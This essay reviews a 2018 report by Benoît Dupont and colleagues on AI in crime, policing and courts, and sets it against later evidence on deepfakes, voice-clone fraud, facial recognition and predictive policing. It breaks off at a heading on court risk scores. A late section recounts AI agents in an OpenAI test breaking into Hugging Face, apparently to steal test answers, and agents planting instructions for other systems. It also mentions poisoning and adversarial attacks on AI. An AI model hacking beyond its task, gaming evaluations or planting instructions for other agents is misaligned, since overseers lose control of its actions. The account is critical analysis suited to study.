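# Benoît Dupont's report on artificial intelligence in crime and criminal justice

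## How the report came about and what it set out to do

*Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Crime and Criminal Justice* is a report on how offenders, police forces, courts and correctional services use artificial intelligence (AI), or might soon use it. Benoît Dupont, Yuan Stevens, Hannes Westermann and Michael Joyce wrote it in Montréal for the Korean Institute of Criminology, a research institute in Seoul. The report is dated December 2018. Dupont observed in the preface that the subject had drawn a great deal of press attention but very little scientific research. The team responded with a survey of about 160 pages. It opens with a primer on the technology, covers the main groups involved in a criminal case, and ends with four challenges for any agency thinking of buying such tools: ethics, effectiveness, procurement (how an agency chooses, buys and contracts for a system) and appropriation,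 the report's term for how professionals adopt, adapt, resist or sabotage a tool in daily work.

### The authors and the commission

Dupont, the senior author, is a criminologist who works on cybercrime. According to *Benoît Dupont*, an author page from his French publisher, Dunod, he is a full professor at the Université de Montréal, holds the Canada Research Chair in Cybersecurity and in 2014 founded SERENE-RISC, a network that links cybersecurity researchers with the people who apply their findings. Stevens finished her law degrees at McGill University in 2017 and began research on AI governance that year at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, according to Feminist Media Studio's *Yuan Y. Stevens*. Her list of talks, *Speaking*, includes one from 2018 on discrimination, AI and the criminal justice system. Westermann was 23 and had just started a doctorate in law at the Université de Montréal,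 on AI applied to legal work, when the university's Cyberjustice Laboratory introduced him in September 2018. Joyce was a doctoral student by November 2019, when he won a scholarship from a second chair that Dupont held, on the prevention of cybercrime.

Justicia's short notice of the release, *Report on IA in the Context of Crime and Criminal Justice* (2019), credits the work to Dupont "with students", a description that fits Westermann and Joyce better than Stevens.

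They were based at the International Centre for Comparative Criminology (CICC, from its French initials), founded in 1969. The centre counted 60 regular researchers and described itself as the largest grouping of crime researchers in the French-speaking world (CICC, 2019). It is easily confused with the International Centre for the Prevention of Crime, also in Montréal, which had no part in the report, especially because the prevention centre appears beside the Korean institute, now called the Korean Institute of Criminology and Justice, in the newsletter of a network of crime institutes that work with the United Nations (PNI, 2025).

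Dupont put the report online on 20 November 2019, almost a year after the date on its title page, and sources use both years. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's notice and a second university page give 2018, while Stevens's publication list, *Writing*, gives 2019. The earlier year better fits the contents, because the authors were still adding press articles in the second half of December 2018 and describe the field as it stood that month.

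In Sup Han, then president of the Korean institute, called the report the second joint research project of the institute and the Université de Montréal. In his foreword, he wrote warmly about the technology and hoped the work would help lead the way in applying AI to needs such as DNA analysis, gunshot detection, crime forecasting and the identification of people in video. The university's web notices repeat that passage almost word for word, so anyone who read only the notices would expect a guide to adoption. The authors were much more reserved, urging every agency considering these systems to be cautious. They wanted the four challenges dealt with before AI became a routine part of criminal procedure.

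### Method and sources

Dupont and his co-authors called their report exploratory. They gathered published examples from around the world and did not collect their own data or test any systems. They arranged the examples in the order a criminal case follows: someone commits a crime, the police detect it, a court judges it, and correctional services carry out the sentence. For each stage, they described the known uses of AI, the uses they expected in the near future, and the ethical and practical barriers.

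The chapter on offenders, which Dupont and his co-authors admitted was more speculative than the rest, covers only AI abilities that existed in 2018 or seemed close to existing. It leaves out accidents, such as a crash involving a self-driving car, and treats AI throughout as a tool whose designer or operator is responsible for the harm. They wanted to avoid doomsday scenarios because "there is always a large gap between what is possible and what is probable".

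The report's sources vary in quality. The technical primer draws on standard scientific work, including the 2015 review of deep learning in *Nature* by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, but many of the other footnotes cite newspapers, technology magazines and company websites. For example, according to the introduction, software could spot issues in contracts with 94% accuracy, against 85% for human lawyers. The source is the blog of LawGeex, a company that sells contract-review software. The figure may well be right, but a reader cannot tell from it how the company picked the contracts or the lawyers, or whether the result would hold elsewhere.

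A review of this kind can show the range of uses and establish that a product exists, that an agency has tried it, and what its maker promises. It cannot show how common any use is, since journalists write about striking cases, or whether a tool works, since that requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. The weakness is greatest for criminal uses. Companies and police forces announce what they have bought, while criminals mostly keep quiet, so a lack of press reports is poor evidence that criminals are not using AI. Dupont and his co-authors partly acknowledged this when they wrote that criminal use of AI was either rare or had not yet reached the scale at which people would notice.

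Some of the citations are also imprecise. The introduction includes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's idea of a "barrier of meaning", which is that AI lacks the common sense people use to understand new situations, but the footnote cites a paper on image recognition by three other researchers. The idea may have come through Westermann, who told the Cyberjustice Laboratory that he had heard Mitchell lecture on it in Montréal that August.

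### From hand-written rules to deep learning

Dupont and his co-authors wrote the report during a heated debate about AI's prospects. One forecast put 47% of American jobs at risk of automation, and Ray Kurzweil predicted that AI would surpass human general intelligence by 2029. Others were more doubtful. A blogger announced an "AI winter", a collapse of interest and research that did not come, and experiments showed that noise too faint for a person to see could make a system classify a dog as an ostrich. Dupont and his co-authors narrowed the report's subject rather than take a side.

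The report defines general AI as a system that would match or exceed people in every field and carry knowledge from one field to another. One proposed test is whether a machine could enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as playing a board game or identifying images. Dupont and his co-authors classed all AI that existed in 2018 as narrow. AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol two years earlier, could not apply its skill to anything but Go. They judged general AI to be a long way off and did not discuss it further.

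Dupont and colleagues explained how narrow AI works through the running example of a program that has to decide whether an animal is a cat or a dog.

The oldest method is to write the rules by hand. A programmer might decide that an animal with whiskers is a cat and any other animal is a dog. This rule fails for a cat that has lost its whiskers. A programmer can add more rules, but much of what people know is hard to put into words (the report's example is riding a bicycle), and the program will still fail on cases that nobody foresaw. Dupont and his co-authors overstate the method's limits when they add that a chess program written this way could never surpass its author's knowledge of chess. IBM's Deep Blue relied heavily on hand-written chess knowledge, yet it beat the world champion in 1997 because it could search through far more positions than any person.

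With machine learning, the programmer instead collects a large number of pictures, labels each one "cat" or "dog", and lets the system find the patterns that separate the two groups. The system classifies a picture, measures its error, adjusts itself slightly and repeats the process many times. After this training it can classify new pictures. In traditional machine learning, a person still has to choose the features, which are the measurable properties the system uses. For a system that predicts house prices, the number of bedrooms is a useful feature and the colour of the walls probably isn't. Choosing good features takes time and knowledge of the field, and is very hard for raw images or speech.

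Deep learning, a form of machine learning, removes that step. It passes the data through many layers of simple calculating units, which learn the features from the data. With cats and dogs, the first layer might detect basic visual patterns, the second whiskers, tails and paws, and the third the differences between the two animals as wholes. The report attributes deep learning's recent success to larger collections of data, better algorithms, and graphics chips that happen to suit the calculations. The drawback is that nobody wrote the rule down, so people can't read it to see why the program failed, as they can with the whiskers program.

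All of this is supervised learning, which relies on labelled examples. A system can also look for patterns in unlabelled data, which banks can use to spot unusual payments. In reinforcement learning, a system starts with random actions, and training strengthens those that lead to the goal, such as winning a game. The report also describes generative adversarial networks, which are relevant to its chapter on crime. One network produces fake images while another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves against the other until the fakes look almost real.

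The cat-or-dog example makes the method look better than it is in one respect, because everybody agrees on which pictures show cats. The records that a criminal justice system would learn from are less clear-cut, since an arrest record reflects where the police were looking as well as what people did.

### Four risks of narrow AI

The report attributes most of the dangers of narrow AI to its being an efficient means to goals that may not suit the people they affect. Someone may have framed a goal badly, or the designers may have other interests and face few legal or market constraints. The report groups the dangers under four headings.

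The first is privacy, because a system can work out facts that a person never disclosed. Dupont and his co-authors retold the story of a teenage girl who received coupons for pregnancy products from Target, an American retail chain, although she had told neither the company nor her parents that she was pregnant. Target had inferred it from her purchases of skin care products and supplements. Their only source for this was a 2012 *Forbes* article. They also cited stronger evidence, a 2013 study in which Michal Kosinski and colleagues predicted traits such as political views and sexuality from Facebook likes.

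Nudging means steering what people do, often without their noticing. The report's example was Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on 87 million Facebook users and allegedly used personality profiles to aim advertisements at voters in the 2016 American election. The report rightly hedged this account with "supposedly" and "is said to have", since having the data does not prove that the company's advertisements changed many votes. For that claim, the report cited an interview with a whistleblower.

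The report's third heading is discrimination, which arises because a machine learning system that learns from biased decisions will repeat them. The report describes a hypothetical tool for screening job applicants in the technology sector that learns a historical preference for men and then favours traits associated with men. The footnote cites a Reuters report that Amazon had scrapped such a tool.

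Opacity, the last of the four, makes the other three harder to detect. Sometimes a company treats its algorithm as a trade secret and hands over only the result, and sometimes even the engineers may struggle to explain how a deep learning system reached its answer. The authors named no particular case at this point, but they said that people who cannot find out how a public agency reached a decision may contest and appeal every one.

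These examples come from shops, elections and hiring. The same faults are more serious in a criminal case because a defendant, unlike a shopper, cannot go elsewhere.

### Kafka rather than Orwell

In the preface, Dupont argued that public interest in AI and crime owes much to science fiction about machines that foresee individual crimes and keep order by taking away people's freedom. He thought such outcomes unlikely, and suggested that Franz Kafka could well be a better guide to what AI would do in the justice system than George Orwell or Philip K. Dick.

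Dupont named Orwell, Dick and Kafka but not their books, though the references are easy to identify. In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* the state watches everyone. In Dick's story "The Minority Report" the police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. In Kafka's *The Trial* a court prosecutes a man who never learns the charge against him. The systems in Orwell's and Dick's stories largely do what the people in charge want. Dupont expected systems that fall short of their advertising and institutions that adopt them awkwardly, with "many disappointments and failures" and some unfair outcomes that nobody could have predicted. People would face bad decisions from offices unable to explain them. He called this the "duller reality of criminal justice bureaucracies" and thought that science fiction often failed to imagine it.

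The authors did not take this view throughout. In the executive summary they warned that AI could give the police unprecedented powers of surveillance and social control, and pointed to China's extensive use of face recognition in its cities. That warning is much closer to Orwell, and it calls for a different response. Better testing and a right of appeal would help someone a system has wrongly flagged, but would do little about a camera network that identifies everyone correctly, where the question is whether the police should have it at all.

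## Criminal uses of AI, as foreseen in 2018 and as they developed

The chapter on offenders begins with FakeApp, a free program that a Reddit user released in early 2018. It puts one person's face on another person's body in a video. People downloaded it more than 100,000 times. Some jokingly put the actor Nicolas Cage into films he had never appeared in, but many made pornographic videos of film stars, friends and former partners. Such videos are deepfakes, which are realistic images, videos or voice recordings of a person made or altered with AI.

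Dupont and his co-authors considered criminal use of AI rare and their chapter on it speculative, but they described deepfake pornography and automated telephone fraud as already happening. Their caution was much more justified for some of the crimes in the chapter than for others.

### Cheap data, software and hardware

The chapter first argues that offenders could get everything they needed to build an AI tool. Large technology companies guard their data, but an offender can use public datasets, collect posts from social networks, or buy personal records from data brokers and thieves. Have I Been Pwned, a website where people check whether their data has leaked, listed almost 6 billion accounts at the time. Researchers publish their methods openly, the main programming frameworks cost nothing, and free online courses teach people to use them. A suitable graphics chip cost several hundred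 dollars, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rented out more powerful machines.

This shows that an offender could build such a tool, but not that many would. Dupont and his co-authors conceded that machine learning is hard even for trained engineers. Later in the chapter, they returned to FakeApp and made the stronger point that one skilled person can write a program that almost anyone can then use. Events since have followed that pattern more closely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on the risks of AI, many tools for making harmful fake content are now free or cheap, need no technical skill and leave the user anonymous.

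### The three expected effects

According to the chapter, existing threats will grow, new ones will appear, and attacks will become more effective, better targeted and harder to trace. This list comes from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 and covers a period of about five years ahead.

Brundage and colleagues derived each effect from properties of the technology. A trained system can often do a task more cheaply than a person, and copies of it can do the task many more times. More offenders can therefore afford a given attack, and they can aim it at victims who were not worth the effort before. New threats appear because software can do things most people can't, such as convincingly imitate a particular voice, and because AI systems have weaknesses that attackers can exploit.

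The change in character follows from a trade-off attackers face between scale and persuasion. In phishing, an attacker sends messages while posing as a trusted source, such as a bank. Bulk phishing takes little effort but fools few people. Spear phishing, in which the attacker researches one person and tailors a message to them, works better but takes skilled labour. If software does the research and writing, the attacker can send tailored messages in bulk. Software also puts distance between offender and victim, which makes the offender harder to trace and perhaps less inhibited.

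Dupont and his co-authors borrowed this framework from Brundage and colleagues, who predicted these effects only if nobody developed adequate defences. The chapter lists the effects without that condition. It is also almost entirely about crime committed through computers, while Brundage and colleagues gave a good deal of space to physical attacks, such as drones carrying explosives.

### A phishing experiment on Twitter

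Phishing is a form of social engineering, the practice of influencing people to give up information, money or access. The chapter's best evidence that AI could improve phishing is an experiment that Seymour and Tully, of the security company ZeroFOX, described in *Weaponizing data science for social engineering*, a paper for two security conferences in 2016. Their program selected Twitter users who looked valuable or easy to fool, wrote each one a short message on a subject the person often posted about, and sent it at an hour when the person was usually active. Each message contained a harmless link in place of a malicious one.

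The program sent messages to 90 people. Dupont and his co-authors reported that between 33 and 66% of the targets clicked, compared with 5 to 14% for mass phishing. The original paper gives the lower figure as 30%. It also reports a 45% rate for spear phishing by hand, which the chapter omits.

The range is wide because it was hard to tell which clicks came from people. Every link received visits, but some came from software that social networks use to check posted links. In a later version of the paper, *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media*, Seymour and Tully (2018) explained that 30% of the clicks came through Twitter's own application, which they took to mean real people. They counted another 36% as probably human because of the countries the clicks came from. The 30% figure is safer, and it puts the program well above mass phishing and below a careful human attacker.

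Seymour and Tully also ran a two-hour contest between the program and a person who pasted in ready-made messages. The program reached 819 people and got up to 275 clicks, a success rate of 34%. The person got 49 clicks, but the two accounts differ on how many people he or she contacted. The number is about 200 in Seymour and Tully's conference slides, which gives a success rate of 25%, and 129 in the 2018 version, which gives 38%. It is therefore unclear whose messages were more tempting, though the program was plainly faster.

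Neither test measured fraud, since someone who clicks on a link has not yet handed over a password. The 5 to 14% figure came from earlier studies of phishing campaigns, not from a control group on Twitter.

### Fraud by telephone and cloned voice

The chapter's account of telephone fraud relies on a single case from the security journalist Brian Krebs. Someone took a call from an apparent employee of a credit alert service. The voice was realistic and answered simple questions, but a human fraudster took over when they became harder. Dupont and his co-authors also point to Lyrebird, a Montréal company founded in 2017 that could synthesize a copy of a voice from a few recorded sentences, and warn that offenders might use such copies to pose as a victim's relatives.

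Offenders now use AI to impersonate people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists documented cases in which executives transferred millions to fraudsters and ordinary people sent smaller sums to impostors posing as a loved one. In one study it cites, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. Since April 2025, the FBI has also recorded campaigns that use AI voices to impersonate senior American officials, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

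The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) provides the best available count. It covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center and reports those related to AI separately for the first time. In 2025 the centre received 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million, or about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. The average loss was roughly $40,000, nearly double the average for all complaints. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Calls that imitate a relative in distress, the crime closest to the chapter's warning, cost victims just over $5 million, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

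These figures depend on victims noticing and reporting that AI was involved, and the FBI has acknowledged that they may be too low. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes in 2025* (2026) notes that the Consumer Federation of America, a consumer group, puts the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. That is about seven times the FBI's figure, and the group's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's, so the group seems to have applied a general correction for unreported crime rather than measured AI-enabled fraud separately.

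The chapter also imagined massive fraud without human operators. At a security conference in August 2026, Eric Huber, who investigates fraud for TD Bank, described scams that people still carry out. According to SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026), he showed software that tracks the scams' victims, suggests replies, translates and clones voices. Many of the people using it were trafficking victims held in compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar. Huber said that the tools "help some poor person do the scamming" and do not automate the scam. Much as in Krebs's anecdote, the software makes each worker more productive.

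It is less clear how much a chatbot adds to a fraudster's abilities. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai and colleagues (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked language models for help with romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives over a series of requests. The models gave only limited help, but a determined offender might get more, because the team did not use advanced methods of getting round the models' safeguards. The team also tested only text, not cloned voices or faces.

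### Influence campaigns

The last form of social engineering the chapter covers is astroturfing, or faking grassroots support with accounts run by a few people. The main example is an American public consultation on abolishing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. A data scientist found 1.3 million comments so similar in construction that they were probably fake. Dupont and his co-authors expected AI to make such campaigns more efficient by managing the fake accounts, varying the wording enough to escape detection, and tailoring each message to its reader.

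Language models can write the messages. In an experiment with 8,221 participants, reviewed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI-written propaganda raised agreement by 21 percentage points, and real covert propaganda raised it by 23. So AI would make a campaign cheaper but not more persuasive. Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. When AI companies investigated influence operations that used their products, they found little sign that people had widely shared the content, and only around 1% of the material flagged as misleading on social media counted as AI-generated. One likely reason is that writing was never the expensive part of a campaign, which still has to get its messages in front of people and make them care. The chapter was right about what AI could write but said little about this obstacle.

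### Deepfakes

Dupont and his co-authors expected deepfakes to do harm in two ways. A fake video could ruin someone's reputation or career, even if the person denied it. Once people knew that any recording might be fake, a politician caught on a real one could also claim it was fake. Their political example was a comedian's video of a Greek minister, which they dated to 2016. The media spent days unsure whether it was real. That was two years before FakeApp, so the public already had doubts about video before AI fakes.

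The chapter was most clearly too cautious about sexual images, because its own opening pages describe people making them of classmates and former partners. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a later survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had created intimate images of them without their consent. Schools have reported pupils using "nudify" apps on their classmates, most of them girls. In interviews for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), people who deal with harmful online content for a living described a steep rise in its volume.

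None of this evidence shows how common AI-enabled crime is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that systematic data on the frequency and severity of these harms are still limited. Most of what researchers know comes from databases of reported incidents, which grow with media attention as well as with actual harm. Many victims of fraud or abuse do not report it out of embarrassment or fear. Nobody can therefore check whether "rare" was accurate in 2018 or measure how much AI-enabled crime has grown since.

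The chapter proposed detection software and public education as defences against fakes. Both have proved weaker than hoped. Detection tools perform about 50% worse on deepfakes in circulation than on the test collections researchers normally use. In one study, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people recognised from 10.7% to only 21.6%. Detection also does little to help with sexual images, which can harm the person shown even when everyone knows they are fake.

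### Cyberattacks

The chapter divides a hacking attack into three stages. The attacker finds a weakness in a system, uses it to get in without setting off an alarm, and then explores the system for valuable data. Laboratory research supported the idea of automating the first two stages. Researchers had used neural networks to find software faults and guess passwords, and had trained a system to alter malicious programs until anti-virus software let them through. Dupont and his co-authors called automating the last stage "more far-fetched", because an intruder has to react to whatever turns up.

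In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. AI agents are systems that plan and carry out many steps by themselves. According to *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), these agents found exposed login details, combined several previously unknown software faults to get administrator-level access, and ran code on dozens of servers.

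That incident was a company's test gone wrong, so it is better evidence of what the technology can do than of how offenders use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI in their operations. It leaves open whether AI has made cyberattacks more numerous or more severe, because researchers cannot easily separate AI's effect from that of other changes.

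### Attacks on AI systems

AI systems can also be the targets of crime. Faint noise made one system mistake a dog for an ostrich, and altered physical objects can cause similar errors. In one experiment, a system that watched a video feed classified a specially printed plastic turtle as a gun from every angle, and stripes on a traffic sign can make a self-driving car misread it. The attacker usually needs access to the system, but can sometimes train an imitation and practise on that. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the data that a system learns from. Dupont and his co-authors noted that this is often impossible, because most attackers have no control over the data. It becomes easier when a developer gathers data from the public, or when a security system keeps updating its model of normal activity and an intruder can gradually shift that model.

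This group best fits the label "speculative". All the chapter's examples are experiments, and the later crime figures don't measure attacks on AI because the FBI has no category for them among its crime types. The chapter also could not have covered a weakness of newer systems, which take instructions in ordinary language and may obey text that a stranger has left for them to read. Lemieux and Abouzeid recount that some agents planted instructions for other automated systems in security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026.

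### AI as a tool, and crimes by AI agents

Dupont and his co-authors were writing about narrow AI, so they treated every system as somebody's tool and did not discuss whether one could itself be an offender. There is a good case for this, because criminal law generally needs a defendant who can form an intention and be punished, and a fraudster should not escape by blaming the software. Treating AI as a tool works for almost every crime in the chapter, and it still works for the fraud compounds that Huber described, where people give the orders and take the money. Leaving out general AI also limited the discussion to things that police might encounter within a few years.

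Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, argues that criminologists should stop thinking of AI only as a tool. He builds on an earlier division into crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. The 2018 chapter covers only the first two, although a software agent had bought illegal goods online in 2015, and by 2017 researchers had written about trading and pricing systems that manipulated markets or colluded.

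Campedelli is mainly concerned with agents that deal with one another. For example, two pricing agents might learn to keep prices high together even though nobody told them to. He distinguishes deviant behaviour, which breaks a norm, from unlawful behaviour, which breaks a rule of any kind, and criminal behaviour, which breaks the criminal law. The distinction lets criminologists study a harmful pattern before a legislature has made it a crime.

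The argument requires only that machines act with some independence, not that they be as intelligent as people. The report missed this possibility when it reasoned that AI was a tool because it was narrow, as if every system had to be either built for one kind of task or equal to people at everything. The language models of 2026 write programs, hold conversations and operate other software, so they are not narrow in the report's sense, and they could cause trouble of their own without matching people in every field.

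The Hugging Face break-in is hard to reconcile with the assumption that AI is a tool. OpenAI's staff built the test environment, gave the agents access to it and set them hacking exercises, including 198 that no model had ever solved. But no person directed the attack. Lemieux and Abouzeid are highly confident that the agents carried it out but much less confident about why, because the investigators disagree. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were apparently trying to steal the answers to the exercises, while outside evaluators found that most had joined out of curiosity about how the test was scored. Some agents refused to take part and called it unethical. The chapter covers only people who deliberately use AI to cause harm, so it would have excluded this episode.

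Lemieux and Abouzeid, two criminologists at Georgetown University, call the agents deviant rather than criminal, because "crime" implies an intention they do not think the systems have. They focus more on who could have prevented the break-in. An OpenAI team had noticed problems in late May, but the company's response was inadequate, and nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning during the test. Hugging Face's security software detected the attack but failed to alert the staff on call. The study cannot show how common such behaviour is, because it covers 18 incidents that became known because something went wrong and someone disclosed it.

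Not all critics of the tool assumption want to put machines on trial. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, rejects the idea because an agent is hard to trace and its intent would be hard to establish in court. It proposes strict liability, which requires no proof of intent, for users who run risks that are common knowledge and for developers where the risks are systemic. Knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards would be a separate offence. Like the report, the paper holds designers and operators responsible, but it proposes legal changes that the report did not consider necessary. In the Hugging Face case, no person seems to have intended the break-in, so identifying the designer as the responsible party would not be enough for a conviction under most existing criminal offences.

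## AI in policing, courts and corrections, then and since

Police forces and courts publish policies, answer lawsuits and sometimes submit to audits, so readers can check much of what Dupont and his co-authors wrote about them in 2018.

The report describes many police tools. Microsoft's PhotoDNA compares pictures with a database of known child abuse images, and the FBI had invested in research on reading tattoos. Interpol was finishing a database of voice samples for 192 police agencies. Microphones in more than 90 American cities monitored for gunshots. Other software would annotate body camera footage, speed up DNA matching, or search seized phones for messages in which an adult seems to be luring a child. The most dubious example is Faception, an Israeli company that claimed to recognise terrorists and paedophiles by their faces. "AI" is a loose label for some of these tools. PhotoDNA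 computes a kind of fingerprint for an image and looks it up in a database. The main DNA example, in which Californian police traced a murder suspect through a relative on a genealogy website, involves no obvious machine learning.

### Live facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares faces in a camera feed with a police watchlist as people pass. The software converts each face into measurements, scores its similarity to the faces on the list, and alerts an officer if a score exceeds a threshold. South Wales Police tried it at the Champions League final in June 2017 and got 2,470 alerts, of which 92% were wrong. London's Metropolitan Police tested similar software at a street carnival in 2016 and 2017, with an error rate of 98%.

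These percentages are easy to misread because the share of alerts that are wrong depends on how many of the people scanned are wanted, as well as on the software. If cameras scan 100,000 faces, of which 50 belong to wanted people, and the software catches 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it gives 45 right alerts and about 1,000 wrong ones. In that case, 96% of the alerts are wrong even though the software judged 99% of the crowd correctly.

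The accuracy of facial recognition also depends on the length of the watchlist, because each added face is another chance for a false match. Dupont and his co-authors illustrated this with Google's FaceNet, which scored 99.6% on a test with 5,000 celebrity pictures but 75% on a much larger one.

British forces now report far fewer errors. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives arrests for the year to September 2025, and the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives the false alerts. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) and Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* describe the force's six-month trial of cameras fixed to lampposts and similar structures in Croydon, south London. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from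 rail trial* (2026) covers the British Transport Police. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists each deployment separately.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| Croydon trial | 470,000 | 1 | 173 |
| British Transport Police trial | over 500,000 | 1 | none directly |
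| Manchester city centre, 29 December 2025 | 34,400 | 0 | 3 |

London's rate is about three false alerts per million faces. At that rate, the hypothetical crowd of 100,000 would produce 45 correct alerts and usually no false ones.

Better software probably explains much of this, but each force also chooses its threshold. The Metropolitan Police typically uses 0.64 and never goes below 0.6, according to its *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people, and none of the figures above include those misses.

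The Metropolitan Police cites tests by the National Physical Laboratory, which found the system balanced by ethnicity and gender at those settings. Yet eight of London's ten false alerts involved black people. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people scanned were black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time. If a quarter were, that would happen less than 0.1% of the time. The make-up of the watchlist matters too, since every false alert matches a passer-by to someone on the list.

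The force also stresses that no false alert led to an arrest in the past year, but false alerts can harm people who aren't arrested. The High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) describes how, near London Bridge in February 2024, the system wrongly identified Thompson, a black community worker, as his brother. Officers questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. The 2018 report had warned that the technology could mistake one sibling for another.

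It is less clear what the cameras achieve. The British Transport Police spent £320,000 and scanned more faces than the Croydon cameras did, but the scans led directly to no arrests. Even in Croydon, nobody knows how many of the 173 people the police would have found without the cameras. Some critics object to the scanning itself, however accurate it is. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, called the technology a mass surveillance tool that could make London feel "like an open prison".

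The law has become more permissive as police policies have become more specific. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in the *Bridges* case, partly because the force had no clear criteria for whom to put on a watchlist or where to use the cameras. In April 2026 the High Court upheld London's newer policy, which allows deployments at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests a particular person will appear. Officers must weigh the effect on people's rights each time, and the system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone it doesn't match. The judges did not consider whether the technology works, and they refused to admit expert reports on its reach and effectiveness.

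The government announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that both would be part of a Police Reform Bill for England and Wales, and that the existing oversight commissioner wants lawmakers to define the safeguards. London's police had already planned to install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year, although campaigners had urged them to wait for Parliament.

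### Predictive policing

PredPol, a company that grew out of research by the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles, forecast where and when crimes would happen by adapting a model of earthquake aftershocks. The model gives each place a steady background rate of earthquakes, and each recent earthquake adds a boost that fades with time and distance. PredPol treated crimes the same way. If a block averages one burglary every ten weeks, a break-in might double the expected rate for the following week, and the software would send patrols there until the effect wore off.

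Using an earthquake algorithm to predict crime makes some sense, because burglars do return to houses and streets they know. But when the designer of the original algorithm tried it on crime data from Chicago, the results cast serious doubt on whether it could be applied to crime. Dupont and his co-authors concluded that such forecasts did not seem much better than ordinary maps of past crime.

They also warned of a feedback loop. For example, if two districts have equal amounts of crime but the police happen to record 31 offences in one and 29 in the other, the software sends the extra patrol to the first. The officers there notice ten offences that nobody would otherwise have reported, so the next forecast starts from 41 against 29. The gap keeps growing although the districts have not changed. In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated PredPol's method on drug records from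 Oakland, California. The method would have targeted black people at about twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was similar.

The loop is weaker for burglary or car theft, which victims usually report whether or not a patrol is nearby. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, 2018) compared patrols guided by the software with patrols guided by analysts in a Los Angeles trial, and found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of arrests. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. The comparison also does not show whether the analysts' patrols were themselves biased.

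Crime fell in some areas where police tried PredPol, including parts of Kent in England and of Los Angeles and Alhambra in California. Dupont and his co-authors were right not to credit the software for the decline. Extra officers may deter crime whether software or a person chooses where to send them, and crime might have fallen anyway. A proper test would send equal patrols to places chosen by the software and by a human analyst.

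PredPol's founders had already tested its model in randomized field trials. Mohler and colleagues (2015) reported in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* that the model predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as analysts did, and that patrols following it reduced crime by an average of 7.4%. The 2018 report overlooks this study, the best evidence in PredPol's favour. It also lists a trial of a different forecasting model in Shreveport, Louisiana, as if the results were still pending, although the RAND Corporation had published them in 2014 and found no significant reduction in crime.

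Los Angeles dropped PredPol in April 2020, citing the cost during the pandemic. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. That year the news site *The Markup* checked 23,631 of its forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below 0.5%. The software was poor at predicting where individual crimes would happen. This does not quite prove it was useless, because serious crime is rare in any small area on any given day, and *The Markup* did not test whether an ordinary crime map would have done better.

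Chicago's Strategic Subject List scored people instead of places, by their estimated risk of shooting someone or being shot. According to Hannah Fry, a mathematician cited in Dupont's report, the police meant to help potential victims but ended up using it as a list of suspects. Consistent with this, a 2016 RAND evaluation found that people on an early version of the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people who were not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Chicago ended the programme in November 2019. Two months later, the city's inspector general criticised the scores as unreliable and faulted their use of arrests that had not led to convictions.

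Other cities made similar decisions. The Council on Criminal Justice's *DOJ Report on AI in Criminal Justice* (2025), a summary of a US Justice Department review, says that police had halted many such programmes by the end of the 2010s because of concerns about effectiveness, bias and civil rights.

### Risk scores in court

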